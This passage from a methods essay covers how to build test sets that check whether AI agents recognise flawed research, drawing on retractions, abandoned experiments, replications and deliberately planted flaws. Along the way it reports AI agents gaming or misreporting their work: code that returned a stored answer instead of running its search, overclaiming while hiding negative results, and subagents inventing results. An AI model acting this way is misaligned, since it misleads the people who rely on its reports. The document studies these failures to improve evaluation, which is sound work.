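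A comment such as "Theorem 2 is incorrect" identifies a result but not the step that fails, which might be anywhere in a long proof or in an earlier lemma. A judge can then credit an agent that objects to Theorem 2 for a bad reason, or reject one that finds the faulty lemma. The two judges handled this uncertainty differently. o3's detection rate would have been 80.4% if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the only judge, and 50.2% if o3 had been. In one case, the withdrawal comment placed the error in equation 13, while a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini assumed that they were the same equation.

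Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, ran into the same problem when they tested complete AI review systems on this set. The best system matched the author's comment exactly in 16.1% of papers, or 26.1% when reports of a similar problem also counted. One comment gave the reason only as "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the judge rejected a review that had questioned the proof of Lemma 9. These systems were designed for machine learning conferences and write general reviews of strengths and weaknesses, so their low scores don't measure how well the underlying models can find errors when asked.

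For a new collection, it is probably best either to discard comments that name only a theorem or to have an expert find the faulty step before testing begins.

### Correct findings that count as false alarms

A notice usually describes the error that led to it, but the paper may contain others, as in SciCoQA. Because of this incomplete-label problem, a correct report of another error counts as a false alarm.

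Suppose a test has 100 papers, each with one listed error and three that nobody has recorded. An agent finds half of each kind, 50 listed and 150 unlisted, and also reports 50 errors that don't exist. Of its 250 reports, 200 are correct, so its true precision is 80%. But the scorer counts only the 50 listed errors as correct, which gives a precision of 20%.

When an agent is equally good at finding listed and unlisted errors, the relationship is simple:

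measured precision = true precision × share of genuine errors in the key

Here that is 80% × 25% = 20%. Even an agent that made no wrong complaints could score at most 25%, though its detection rate on the listed errors would be unaffected.

Papers with several errors are not unusual. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined all 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in 60 AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. That is an average of more than four mistakes per paper, though the researchers considered only 86 to be more substantive. If an answer key had listed only one mistake per paper and the checker had found all 60, its measured precision would have been 19%.

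The results from WithdrarXiv-Check suggest a similar gap. o3 made about 1,176 reports, an average of 4.8 on each of 245 papers. It matched the author's comment in about 118 papers, so SPOT's rule would give it a precision of about 10%. Zhang and Abernethy instead asked the judging models whether each report was correct in its own right, and both judges accepted 350, or about 30%. They call this result a rough estimate, since no human checked the verdicts and the judges again differed widely.

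Son and colleagues treat SPOT's labels as complete, based on case studies of four papers. Experts checked the reports from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these papers and found one real error missing from the labels, a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Four papers is a small sample, and Son and colleagues recommend a second expert review because some errors may be missing.

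Still, missing labels probably do not explain most of o3's low precision on SPOT. Its scores imply that about 19 of its roughly 315 reports per run matched the key. For its true precision to reach even 50%, about 138 of the unmatched reports would have to be correct, and the case studies give no sign of nearly that many. Missing labels become a bigger problem as models improve, because a better model finds more of the genuine errors that the key leaves out.

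*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors disclosed 109 errors when they posted corrected versions on arXiv. It also counts reports that match no disclosed error, but more cautiously describes the total as an upper limit on false alarms. That seems the right way to present any score based on authors' notices.

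### What expert checking can repair

The cheapest repair is to have experts judge a random sample of the unmatched reports. If *p* is the measured precision and *q* is the share of unmatched reports that turn out to be correct, then:

corrected precision = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Suppose experts check 50 unmatched reports from a system with a measured precision of 6.1% and find that 10 are correct. The corrected precision is 6.1% + 93.9% × 20%, or about 25%. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error, but the result is still far more informative than the original figure.

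In pooled checking, the builder combines error reports from several systems and human reviewers, removes duplicates, and has experts judge each report without knowing its source. The builder then adds the confirmed errors to the answer key and rescores every system.

The pool needs varied sources because different reviewers notice different problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers and AI systems mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers. If the pool came from one model, the new key would favour that model, and correct findings by others would still count against them.

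Pooling can correct the precision scores of the systems in the pool. It can't establish a full detection rate, because an error that everyone missed is still missing from the key. A new system may also report errors that no system in the pool found, so experts have to judge its unmatched reports as well.

The experts need to know the field. In one of the SPOT case studies, o3 raised a plausible but mistaken objection that a single type of measurement did not support the reported chemical yields, which the authors had confirmed with a second method. When SPOT's reviewers were unsure about a report, they asked the paper's authors. Severity is even harder to agree on. In the study of 60 AI papers, the checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as more substantive and the human researchers rated 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

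### Sound papers and the delay before retraction

The test also needs sound papers to measure the false-alarm rate, and expert checking of failed papers does not provide them. A withdrawn paper often has no corrected version to use as the sound paper. *Retractions Revisited* instead pairs each fraudulent paper with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, usually on the same topic. *Beyond Correctness* uses two papers still on arXiv for each withdrawn one.

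Such controls help keep an agent from guessing by subject or date, but nobody has certified that they are sound, and some may not have been retracted yet. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a median delay of two years between publication and retraction for articles published from 1980 to 2014, with shorter delays in the later years. In Oppenlaender's more recent data, the median delays for the ten publishers range from weeks to years.

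For the papers that Barkallah and colleagues studied, the corrected versions their authors posted may be better controls, provided the revisions changed little else. Otherwise, older papers are safer controls because readers have had more time to find problems in them. But older papers, sound or retracted, are also more likely to be in a model's training data. A model may not remember a retraction, but a builder can't assume that it has forgotten. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) found that three models each denied more than 80% of the retractions in his sample. Using only recent papers reduces the risk that a model remembers them, but it leaves fewer known failures to collect because many papers that journals will eventually retract have no notice yet.

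## Collecting abandoned experiments and agents' own failed runs

Researchers abandon a lot of work long before it could be published. Someone tries a change to a model, sees no improvement and moves on, leaving some code, a log and perhaps a line in a notebook. This material is useful for testing agents because an agent's underlying model is unlikely to have been trained on it, and the agent can't look up the answer. It also resembles a research agent's daily work more closely than a retracted paper does.

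An abandoned experiment comes with no notice explaining what went wrong. The researcher may have stopped because the idea was wrong, the code was broken, the compute ran out, or something else became more interesting, and the files can look the same in all four cases.

A well-run experiment that shows an idea doesn't work is successful research, so an agent that reports it as failed raises a false alarm. An experiment with a negative result belongs among the failures only if its conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, for example because a bug caused the poor score and the researcher blamed the idea.

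### One negative result and its rival explanations

Suppose a researcher changes how a language model's training updates are scaled, hoping to lower its loss, a measure of prediction error. The original version ends with a loss of 3.280 and the changed version with 3.291. The researcher writes "no gain" and drops the idea.

*The Life of a Negative Result*, a blog post about how AI agents handle failed experiments, lists four possible causes of a negative result: a wrong idea, a bug, random noise, and settings that don't suit the change. If an experiment was abandoned, the run may also have been too short, or the researcher may have lost interest.

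| Explanation | Rerun or check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The code has a bug | Test the changed step on a small case with a known answer, fix it and rerun | The loss improves after the fix |
| Random noise hid a benefit | Run both versions several times with different random seeds | The average gap disappears or reverses |
| The settings didn't suit the change | Tune both versions with the same number of attempts | The changed version wins at its own best settings |
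| The run was too short | Continue both versions to full length | The changed version overtakes the original |
| The researcher lost interest | Ask the researcher or read the messages from that week | The work stopped for a reason unrelated to the result |
| The idea is wrong | Do all the reruns above | The changed version still does no better |

The bug check should come first, because the other reruns are worthless if the code doesn't do what the researcher intended. The blog post gives an example from a Prime Intellect report on AI agents trying to reduce the number of steps in a training task. The model Grok 4.5 twice tried and discarded a promising change called row normalisation, both times because of a scaling bug it had introduced. A collector who trusted the agent's conclusion would have mislabelled a good idea as bad.

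To check for noise, suppose repeated runs of the same code give losses with a standard deviation of 0.010. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.010, or about 0.014, so a gap of 0.011 could easily be noise. With eight runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.010 × √(2/8) = 0.005. If the gap is still 0.011, the 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.021 worse, and "no gain" is a reasonable conclusion. If the gap shrinks to 0.002, the interval runs from 0.012 worse to 0.008 better, which doesn't support "no gain" even though the code is correct.

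In 42 of the Prime Intellect runs, agents found that repeating a recipe with the same seed still gave different losses, because computations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable.

Even after all these reruns, the label covers only the set-up that the researcher tested. In another Prime Intellect run, Claude Opus 5 retried a setting that it had earlier found useless. The rest of its training recipe had changed, and this time the setting produced a record result. A careful label for the example above would be "did not lower the loss in this set-up, over eight runs" rather than "the idea is wrong".

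The noise check alone takes 16 full training runs per item, so collecting problems whose cause somebody has already found will often be more practical.

### Bottlenecks that OpenAI had already solved

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a collection of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from the company's own work. They include unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. Each one delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, hence the name. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches.

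The model under test gets access to the code and to the files left by the original runs, and has to diagnose and explain the cause. The score is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the three models that OpenAI compared, with 5.8%, so the newer GPT-5.5 did no better. That is just over one problem in 20. (One attempt at each of 20 problems can only give a multiple of 5%, so the figure is presumably an average over several attempts.)

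On its own, this score suggests that models are very bad at diagnosing research failures, but OpenAI dropped the set less than three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a review found some of the problems were not solvable under test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. It does not say how many. If half the problems were impossible, 5.8% overall would mean 11.6% of the solvable ones, which is still low. But when models fail nearly every problem, we can't tell from their scores which problems are impossible and which are only hard.

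Perhaps the original teams could run new experiments or ask colleagues, while the model had only the saved files. Before using such a problem, a builder should at least confirm that the files given to the agent contain the evidence for the known cause. A better check is to see whether an expert who doesn't know the answer can solve the problem from the same files.

Another OpenAI set, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 reached a median score of 50.5%, and OpenAI reports a meaningful improvement for two of the GPT-5.6 models, although they still solve only some of the difficult bugs. These scores are much higher than those for diagnosing bottlenecks, but the problems are different and may be graded differently, so the gap doesn't show that models are better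 at debugging. In one analysis of the debugging set, OpenAI counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation.

Most of these tasks start from a problem somebody has already noticed, so they test diagnosis more than recognition. Six tasks in the debugging evaluation come closer to testing recognition, because the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without being told what to look for.

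Both sets leave out experiments that people abandoned without learning why they failed. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also excludes the most puzzling failures. Outsiders can't check the labels because the problems are private.

### Labelling agents' own runs

An agent's failed run usually leaves a fuller record than a person's abandoned experiment, with every command, file and draft in one place. Fei and colleagues used these records to diagnose runs on 100 research tasks. They made most of the tasks from published papers, giving the agent the earlier findings and the unresolved question but withholding the paper's method and results. Thirty of the tasks had a measurable target, while the other 70 gave the agent no indication of whether it was getting closer to an answer.

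The experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and noted whatever had gone wrong without using a preset list of failures. They grouped their notes until no new types appeared. Three experts then independently labelled the 50 sample runs and revised the definitions over five rounds. By the last round, their agreement had reached a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This process produced a list of 45 types of failure.

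The judging agent that labelled all 800 runs had to cite a log line, file name, piece of code or exact number for every failure it reported. On the 50 sample runs, it found 80.7% of the failures that the experts had labelled. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5%. The judging agent also followed a more detailed rubric, so its access to the run's files may not explain the whole difference. Still, some failures are nearly impossible to see without the files. In one run, an agent had to search for the best configuration in a quantum error correction task. Its program contained a real search but returned a stored answer by default. The search ran only if someone changed a switch, which the grader never did.

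The judging agent assigned 12,712 labels, or about 16 per run. Fei and colleagues sort them into four classes by underlying cause.

| Class | Share of all labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that don't match the evidence | 31.0% | A conclusion that the method doesn't support (77.5% of runs) |
| Shallow reasoning and failure to change course | 27.6% | A critical flaw noted in the self-review, with the conclusion left unrevised (82.5% of runs) |
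| Shortcuts and concealed problems | 33.5% | Overclaiming while hiding negative results (78.1% of runs) |
| Engineering faults | 7.9% | Crashes, broken commands and missing output files |

Crashes and similar faults make up a small share of the failures, so a collection built mainly from bug reports with error messages would miss most of what these agents get wrong. Engineering faults also varied more between systems, while the most common failures in the other three classes appeared in nearly every system.

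The labels are good enough to show this pattern, but an expert should check each one before a test uses it for scoring. On the sample runs, 85.4% of the judging agent's labels agreed with the experts' labels. At that rate, about 1,850 of the 12,712 labels would be wrong. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each type of failure, so labels for some types may be considerably less reliable.

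An average run has 16 failures, so there may be hardly any sound runs for measuring false alarms. One solution is to repair a failed run. For example, the agent with the broken baseline claimed that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting energy demand for heating and cooling. The network had barely learned anything and was only slightly better than always predicting the average. Retraining it properly and correcting the claim would produce a matching run without that flaw, although an expert would still have to check for others.

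### Judgement by the authors of unpublished work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* relied on people who had already spent months on a research question to judge an agent's attempt at it. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

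The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. From the logs, the researchers identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgement about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to abandon dead ends
- poor use of the available time and money
- neglect of instructions as the run went on.

A further run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had most of the same problems.

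The logs also show why an agent's notes are a poor source of labels for abandoned ideas. For one of the two questions, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data used to train a model for tables. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents tended to reject reasonable hypotheses after tests with small datasets and weak methods. A log entry such as "hypothesis rejected" is therefore as ambiguous as the researcher's "no gain", and only better-powered reruns would settle it.

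The agents' automated self-reviews raised many of the authors' criticisms and never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agents recognized the failures or would have rejected any paper.

Some errors in the runs are easier to use because the same run also contains the correction. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five. These cases would not include any error that neither the main agent nor the researchers noticed.

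Shadow evaluations probably give some of the best-informed labels available, but each one takes days of an expert's time, and two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which is a problem for testing failure recognition. An agent that concludes "I could not answer this question" has recognised its failure, so a test should accept that as a valid result.

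### Failed replications as labels

Existing replications are a cheaper source of expert labels. A replication applies a study's method to new data, whereas a reproduction repeats the analysis on the original data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had tried to replicate. The replications come from SCORE, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of published claims.

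Each team registered its analysis and its criteria for success before starting. Typically, the new data had to show a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty studies met their criteria and 19 did not, so a system that always predicted success would be right 51% of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) explains that the set includes both outcomes so that agents have to recognise when a result does not hold. Some earlier tests contain only results that can be reproduced.

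The agent receives the paper and one claim from it. It extracts the details of the study, searches for suitable new data, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the criteria are met. Its final decision is compared with the human team's, and 3,128 smaller checkpoints give partial credit. The agent gets prepared data for the later stages, so a failed search doesn't ruin them. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents could design and run the analyses effectively but struggled to find new data.

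A replication can fail even when the original claim is true, because the study may be too small to detect the effect. Suppose 60 of 100 published claims are true and 40 are false, and each replication has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a false claim has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the claimed direction. The replications will then fail for 12 true claims and 39 false ones, so about 24% of the failures concern true claims. If each replication has only a 50% chance of detecting a true effect, that share rises to 43%.

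The new data may also come from a different population or period. An effect on voters in one election may be absent in the next, even though the first study described its sample correctly. The replicators can make mistakes too. Even when a claim is false, the original researchers may have done everything properly but drawn an unlucky sample, in which case their paper contains no error for an agent to find.

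The labels work in ReplicatorBench because the agent must decide whether the new data meet the stated criteria, and the human team's report answers that question. They would work badly in a review test, where the agent sees only the original paper and a failed replication is taken to mean that the paper is flawed. A robustness check may be more useful there, because it analyses the original data in other justifiable ways to show whether the result depends on the researchers' choices. The Center for Open Science is developing a separate benchmark for robustness checks.

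### Rebuilding a failed attempt as a repeatable task

A real failure happens only once, so a test builder has to recreate the situation to find out whether the same agent would repeat the failure or another agent would avoid it. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) did this in *Memphis* with a task that wasn't research. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to produce as many USB desk lamps as it could by sending chat messages to two human workers in Cairo.

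The workers built two. Shops often lacked the right parts, but the model's own decisions did more harm. For example, it used a folding phone stand to hold the first light, bought only one of the shop's five, and never got another.

Ahmed and Khalil then turned the record of this attempt into a simulation. They copied everything the workers had seen, such as prices and stock, into a file of fixed facts. For things the workers had not seen, they drew plausible values at random, separately for each of five versions of the task. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, keeping to these facts. Early versions of the simulation were too easy, so Ahmed and Khalil counted the setbacks in the real chats and made the simulation produce them at similar rates.

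In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial. With a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 without the hint and 4.6 with it. The average of 1.0 is not comparable to the two real lamps, because the simulation covers only the first two shifts, by which point the real attempt had produced none.

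A hint like this would be useful for any rebuilt task. The trials with the hint show that the simulated task can be solved, which was unclear for some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

Ahmed and Khalil also checked whether the agents repeated the original mistakes in 15 trials each without the hint. They labelled the trials themselves and had two models label them separately, with the trial names hidden. The table gives the lowest and highest counts from the three sets of labels.

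| Mistake in the real attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol, of 15 trials | Claude Opus 5.5, of 15 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Refused ready-made stands, bought too few or improvised them | 9–12 | 6–13 |
| Had the lights wired too late | 5–10 | 2–5 |
| Stopped looking for a scarce part that was still available | 7–14 | 11–14 |
| Left too little time for delivery | 2–6 | 0–1 |

Both models often stopped the search too early, but the wide ranges show how much the results depend on who does the labelling. Ahmed and Khalil also point out that the resemblance is partly built in. Stands are scarce in the simulation because they were scarce in Cairo, and Ahmed and Khalil developed it knowing how the real attempt had failed. They have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict performance with real workers.

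Checking a simulation only against its own facts can also miss errors. Another model audited every trial but could not detect that the file made nearly all technicians punctual, when the real ones had missed a promised time in three of five cases. Ahmed and Khalil found the error only when they compared the simulated setbacks with the real ones.

A computational research run should be easier to rebuild, because a builder can restore the code, data and logs without simulating any people. For example, the builder could return a project to the point just before an agent rejected a hypothesis on a weak test, let several agents continue from there, and count how many reject it for the same reason. This is an inherited-project test for any agent that did not produce the original run, and models may treat their own errors differently from ones that somebody else inserted. Scoring only the finished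 product, as Memphis does by counting finished lamps, would not be enough. An agent can repeat a mistake and still report it honestly, so the test should record both what each agent does and what it concludes about its own work.

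## Planting failures in sound research

Someone who plants a failure knows exactly what they changed, so they don't have to work out what went wrong from records that are often poor, as they would with a real failure. They still have to show that the change damages the research and that the rest of the work is sound.

Medical researchers planted errors to test human reviewers long before anyone tested AI this way. In an experiment published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper accepted by the British Medical Journal and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who reviewed it noticed two of the eight on average. In a larger study published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers papers with nine major planted errors each. The reviewers found an average of about 2.6 in the first paper. Low detection rates on planted errors are therefore not unique to AI.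 Neither study measured how often reviewers objected to sound work.

### Steps for planting a failure

If a test gives the agent code and results as well as a report, the builder can plant a failure as follows:

1. Choose a host, run its code and check that it reproduces the reported result. Have an expert read it for existing flaws.
2. Write down the flaw, the reason it is a flaw and the conclusion it should overturn.
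3. Make the smallest edit that introduces the flaw.
4. Run the original and the flawed version with the same random seeds, and check that the conclusion changes.
5. Replace the logs, results and report with ones that come from the flawed run.
6. Show both versions to an expert who doesn't know which is flawed, then reveal the flaw and ask whether it is real and serious.
7. Keep the original as the clean twin, with its logs and report prepared in the same way.

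Research chosen for planting a failure may already have flaws. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used only peer-reviewed papers, all accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, to reduce the risk that a model might find a serious mistake that was already in the paper and lose a point for missing the planted one. Peer review is a weak guarantee, though, given how many mistakes an AI checker found in 60 AI papers. Reproducing the result helps, but a result that depends on a data leak would reproduce too, so somebody still has to read the code.

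Writing the flaw down before editing makes it easier to change the method and not just the wording. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues had a model list facts about an experiment and mark anything the paper left out as unspecified. The model then proposed a flaw from this list before editing the text. The median edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words.

The written description also serves as the answer key. When Ebadian and colleagues checked whether a model had chosen the sound plan for the right reason, they counted an exact match only if the model said what had changed, how, and why that was a flaw. An answer such as "there may be a confound" would not count as an exact match.

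### A planted leak with before-and-after scores

Suppose the host is an invented study of whether gene activity predicts which patients respond to a drug. It has 200 patients, half of whom responded, and measurements of 5,000 genes. The code holds back 50 patients for testing. Using the other 150, it picks the ten genes most closely related to response and trains a classifier on those genes. The report concludes that gene activity predicts response no better than chance, which is 50%.

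The builder first tries the leak from the civil-war research, filling in missing values before splitting the data. In a separate version, the builder leaves that step unchanged but picks the ten genes before the split, using the outcomes of all 200 patients. With 5,000 genes to choose from, some will match the outcomes by luck, including the test patients' outcomes.

The builder then runs all three versions with the same five seeds, which decide who ends up in the test group.

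| Seed | Original | Missing values filled in before the split | Genes picked before the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 78% |
| 2 | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| 3 | 58% | 56% | 82% |
| 4 | 48% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 76% |
| Average | 50.8% | 51.2% | 74.4% |

Filling in missing values early raises accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.5. Picking the genes early raises it by 23.6 points, with an interval from 19.5 to 27.7. (Both intervals are approximate because the five splits reuse the same patients.)

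The first edit is a mistake in method, but the study's conclusion still holds. The item could test whether an agent notices leaks, but the answer key shouldn't list it as failed research. A builder who ran only seed 2 might have kept it anyway, because accuracy rose by two points, or one patient out of 50.

The second edit works as intended. The flawed version's report now claims that ten genes predict response with 74% accuracy, and its log and results file come from the flawed runs. The answer key records that the code picks genes using all 200 patients, so the test patients' outcomes influence the choice and the claim of prediction doesn't hold. The original becomes the clean twin, with files from its own five runs.

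An agent might reject the flawed version only because 74% looks too good. The test should also include sound studies with high scores, so that an agent can't pass by rejecting every high score.

### Editing the text or rerunning the code

Changing a sentence takes much less work than rerunning an experiment, but the correct information usually remains elsewhere in the files. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and deliberately left the correct information in place so that every error would be detectable. One kind of edit makes the abstract contradict the results, for example by changing a speed-up to 2.5 times in the abstract and leaving it at 2.25 in the results.

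The two models that reviewed these papers found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Both are open-weight models that were already old in 2026 (Pixtral Large dates from 2024), so the rates are little evidence about current systems. The types of error are more informative. In another of Alharbi's examples, the original text describes training on separate splits of the data, and the edited text describes training and evaluating on the same split. The edit describes a data leak that never happened, because the reported scores still come from the sound experiment. An agent with access to the code would be right to say that the paper misdescribes it, but the scorer would mark that agent wrong if the answer key listed the error as "inflated result".

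A more careful builder can change the number everywhere it appears, so the files agree with each other but not with the code. Or the builder can change the code and rerun it, as in the gene example.

| What the builder changes | Do the log and report agree? | Does rerunning the code give the reported result? | What can reveal the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report only | No | No | Comparing the files |
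| The log, results and report | Yes | No | Rerunning the code or working out the answer |
| The code, followed by a rerun | Yes | Yes | Judging the method |

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how much the first two rows differ. Dong tested CrossAudit, which runs fixed checks on a piece of work and then has a model audit it. He took 74 programs that had passed tests written by scientists and turned each into a small research package with its inputs, a script to run it, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. He made a clean and a faulty version of each package.

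In 49 of the faulty packages, the files contradicted each other. The report might give a number with two digits swapped, or a value from a different test case. In the other 25, Dong fabricated a result by multiplying it by 1,000 or changing it by 5%, and put the same false value in the log, the results file and the report. A check that traces every reported number to its source caught all 49 contradictions and none of the 25 fabrications.

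The auditing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications. In 21 cases it gave a sound reason, usually after working out the answer from the code. For instance, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It flagged the other two because of its own calculation errors. It also did well on the contradictions, but its prompt already included the tracing check's findings, so that result doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

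A system could therefore get a perfect score on a test made only of text edits by comparing numbers, without understanding any of the research. Dong's fabrications don't test judgement of method either, because their code is sound and anyone who runs it can see that the reported number is wrong. Rerunning the code would not expose the gene leak, because the flawed code does produce 74.4%. Flaws like the gene leak are probably worth the extra effort when testing whether an agent recognises failed research.

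### Keeping the evidence within reach

A planted flaw is a fair test only if the agent can find out that something is wrong. In a review test, the material under review has to contain the evidence. Ebadian and colleagues discarded any item if a checking model could not detect its flaw without consulting the original paper.

In an inherited-project test, the agent decides which files to open and when, so it may find a planted fault late or not at all. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in customer-service agents. In one scenario, the agent tries to change a flight booking and the system reports success, but a planted fault has blocked the change. The agent could discover this by looking up the booking. Some agents looked it up before telling the customer that the flight had changed, some afterwards, and some never did.

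Across their scenarios, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. In only 17 of these runs, the agent saw the evidence before first using the affected information, but ignored or misread it. In the other 27, the agent had not checked in time and saw the evidence only afterwards. A research agent that builds on the leaked gene result without opening the script also fails to check in time.

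Some flaws may be hard for anyone to find. Dong also planted faults in 140 small data tables, such as mixed units, swapped columns and duplicated rows, and kept another 140 clean. A fixed validator written from the documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables and no clean ones. The model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones, and together the two flagged 112 faulty tables. The model caught some faults that the validator couldn't, such as an implausible average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres for atoms whose radii spanned a range of 135.

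But in 20 tables Dong had shuffled the outcome values among 30% of the rows, and the model flagged none of them. The validator had no rule that could catch this. Before counting such items as misses, a builder should show that some method can find them, perhaps by fitting a statistical model and looking for rows it predicts poorly.

### FLAWS, Tampered ML and SciReview

Published test sets mostly plant flaws in text because this can produce hundreds of items without rerunning anything. FLAWS and *Tampered ML* use language models to plant them. For the 2026 benchmark *SciReview*, an expert writes a research text, and a domain expert then adds a few natural-looking conceptual errors and explains each one.

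| | FLAWS | Tampered ML | SciReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | Experiment plans reconstructed from 981 conference papers of 2024–2026 | Research texts written by experts |
| Who planted the flaws | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Domain experts |
| Task | Point to passages that may contain the error | Choose the sounder of two plans | Find the errors in a text |
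| Models tested | Five from 2025 | 22, the newest from mid-2026 | Three from early 2026 |
| Main result | GPT-5 located 39.1% of errors with ten guesses | Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of pairs | GPT-5.4 found 62% of errors on average |

The three percentages aren't comparable because the tasks are so different.

FLAWS contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that invalidates one of its main claims. A model ranks the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 included a correct passage in its first ten for 39.1% of the errors and in its first three for 19.2%. It had also planted 265 of the 713 errors, which makes its lead over the other models harder to interpret. Newer models would probably do better, as they have on other error-finding tests. The set has no copies of the papers without the planted errors, so nine wrong guesses don't lower a model's score.

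In *Tampered ML*, the model has to choose the sounder plan in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the remaining 1,858 are harder than the planting process would normally produce. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, slightly better than Opus 5, but it declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs.

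Opus 5 picked the sound plan roughly 87% of the time in any single side-by-side comparison. When it had to rate each plan alone, it gave the sound one a higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, with 50% expected by chance. Someone reviewing actual research has no twin to compare it with, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the model would review real work.

Details that made a flawed plan look more careful also misled the models. They sometimes preferred such a plan because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice, even when the added detail was the flaw.

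*SciReview* excludes errors that a model could catch by looking up a fact, as well as edits that make the text contradict itself. This should avoid the main weakness of text-only planting, though it needs experts for every item. The benchmark also shows how much a ranking can depend on false positives. When a single false positive fails a whole run, GPT-5.4's score drops from 62% to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores 45%. Such a strict rule is reasonable only if the expert's text has no errors besides the planted ones, because otherwise a model could fail for reporting a real error.

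### Planted labels that are wrong

Filling in missing values early in the gene study was one harmless edit, and Dong found others. When he reran the programs behind his 74 faulty packages and compared the outputs with the reported values, four of the planted faults did not show up. The original outputs were so close to zero that the altered values, even when a thousand times larger, fell within the usual rounding tolerance.

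Experts can disagree about whether a flaw in an experiment plan is serious. To find out how often experts would agree with their labels, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate-level training in machine learning check 210 pairs of plans, with one flawed plan in each pair. The validators first chose the sounder plan without knowing which one was flawed. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious.

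| Blind choice | Pairs | Later judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| The flawed plan | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Overall, the validators accepted 166 of the 210 labels, or 79%. The published estimate for the whole set is higher, at 86%, because the researchers corrected for the sample's larger share of difficult pairs.

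The blind stage is useful because people who already know the intended answer may persuade themselves that it is right. In 46 pairs, the validator preferred the flawed plan and then accepted the label once the flaw was revealed. They may have missed a real flaw until it was explained, or they may have deferred to the explanation. With only one validator per pair, there is no way to tell which, so a cautious builder could keep only the pairs where the blind choice and the final verdict agree. That would leave 114 of the 210 pairs, but it would remove some valid flaws that are hard to see.

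Most of the rejected labels involved a change that the validator considered a legitimate alternative. One validator wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported." Others thought the flaw was too minor to matter, thought the explanation of it was wrong, or needed details that the item left out.

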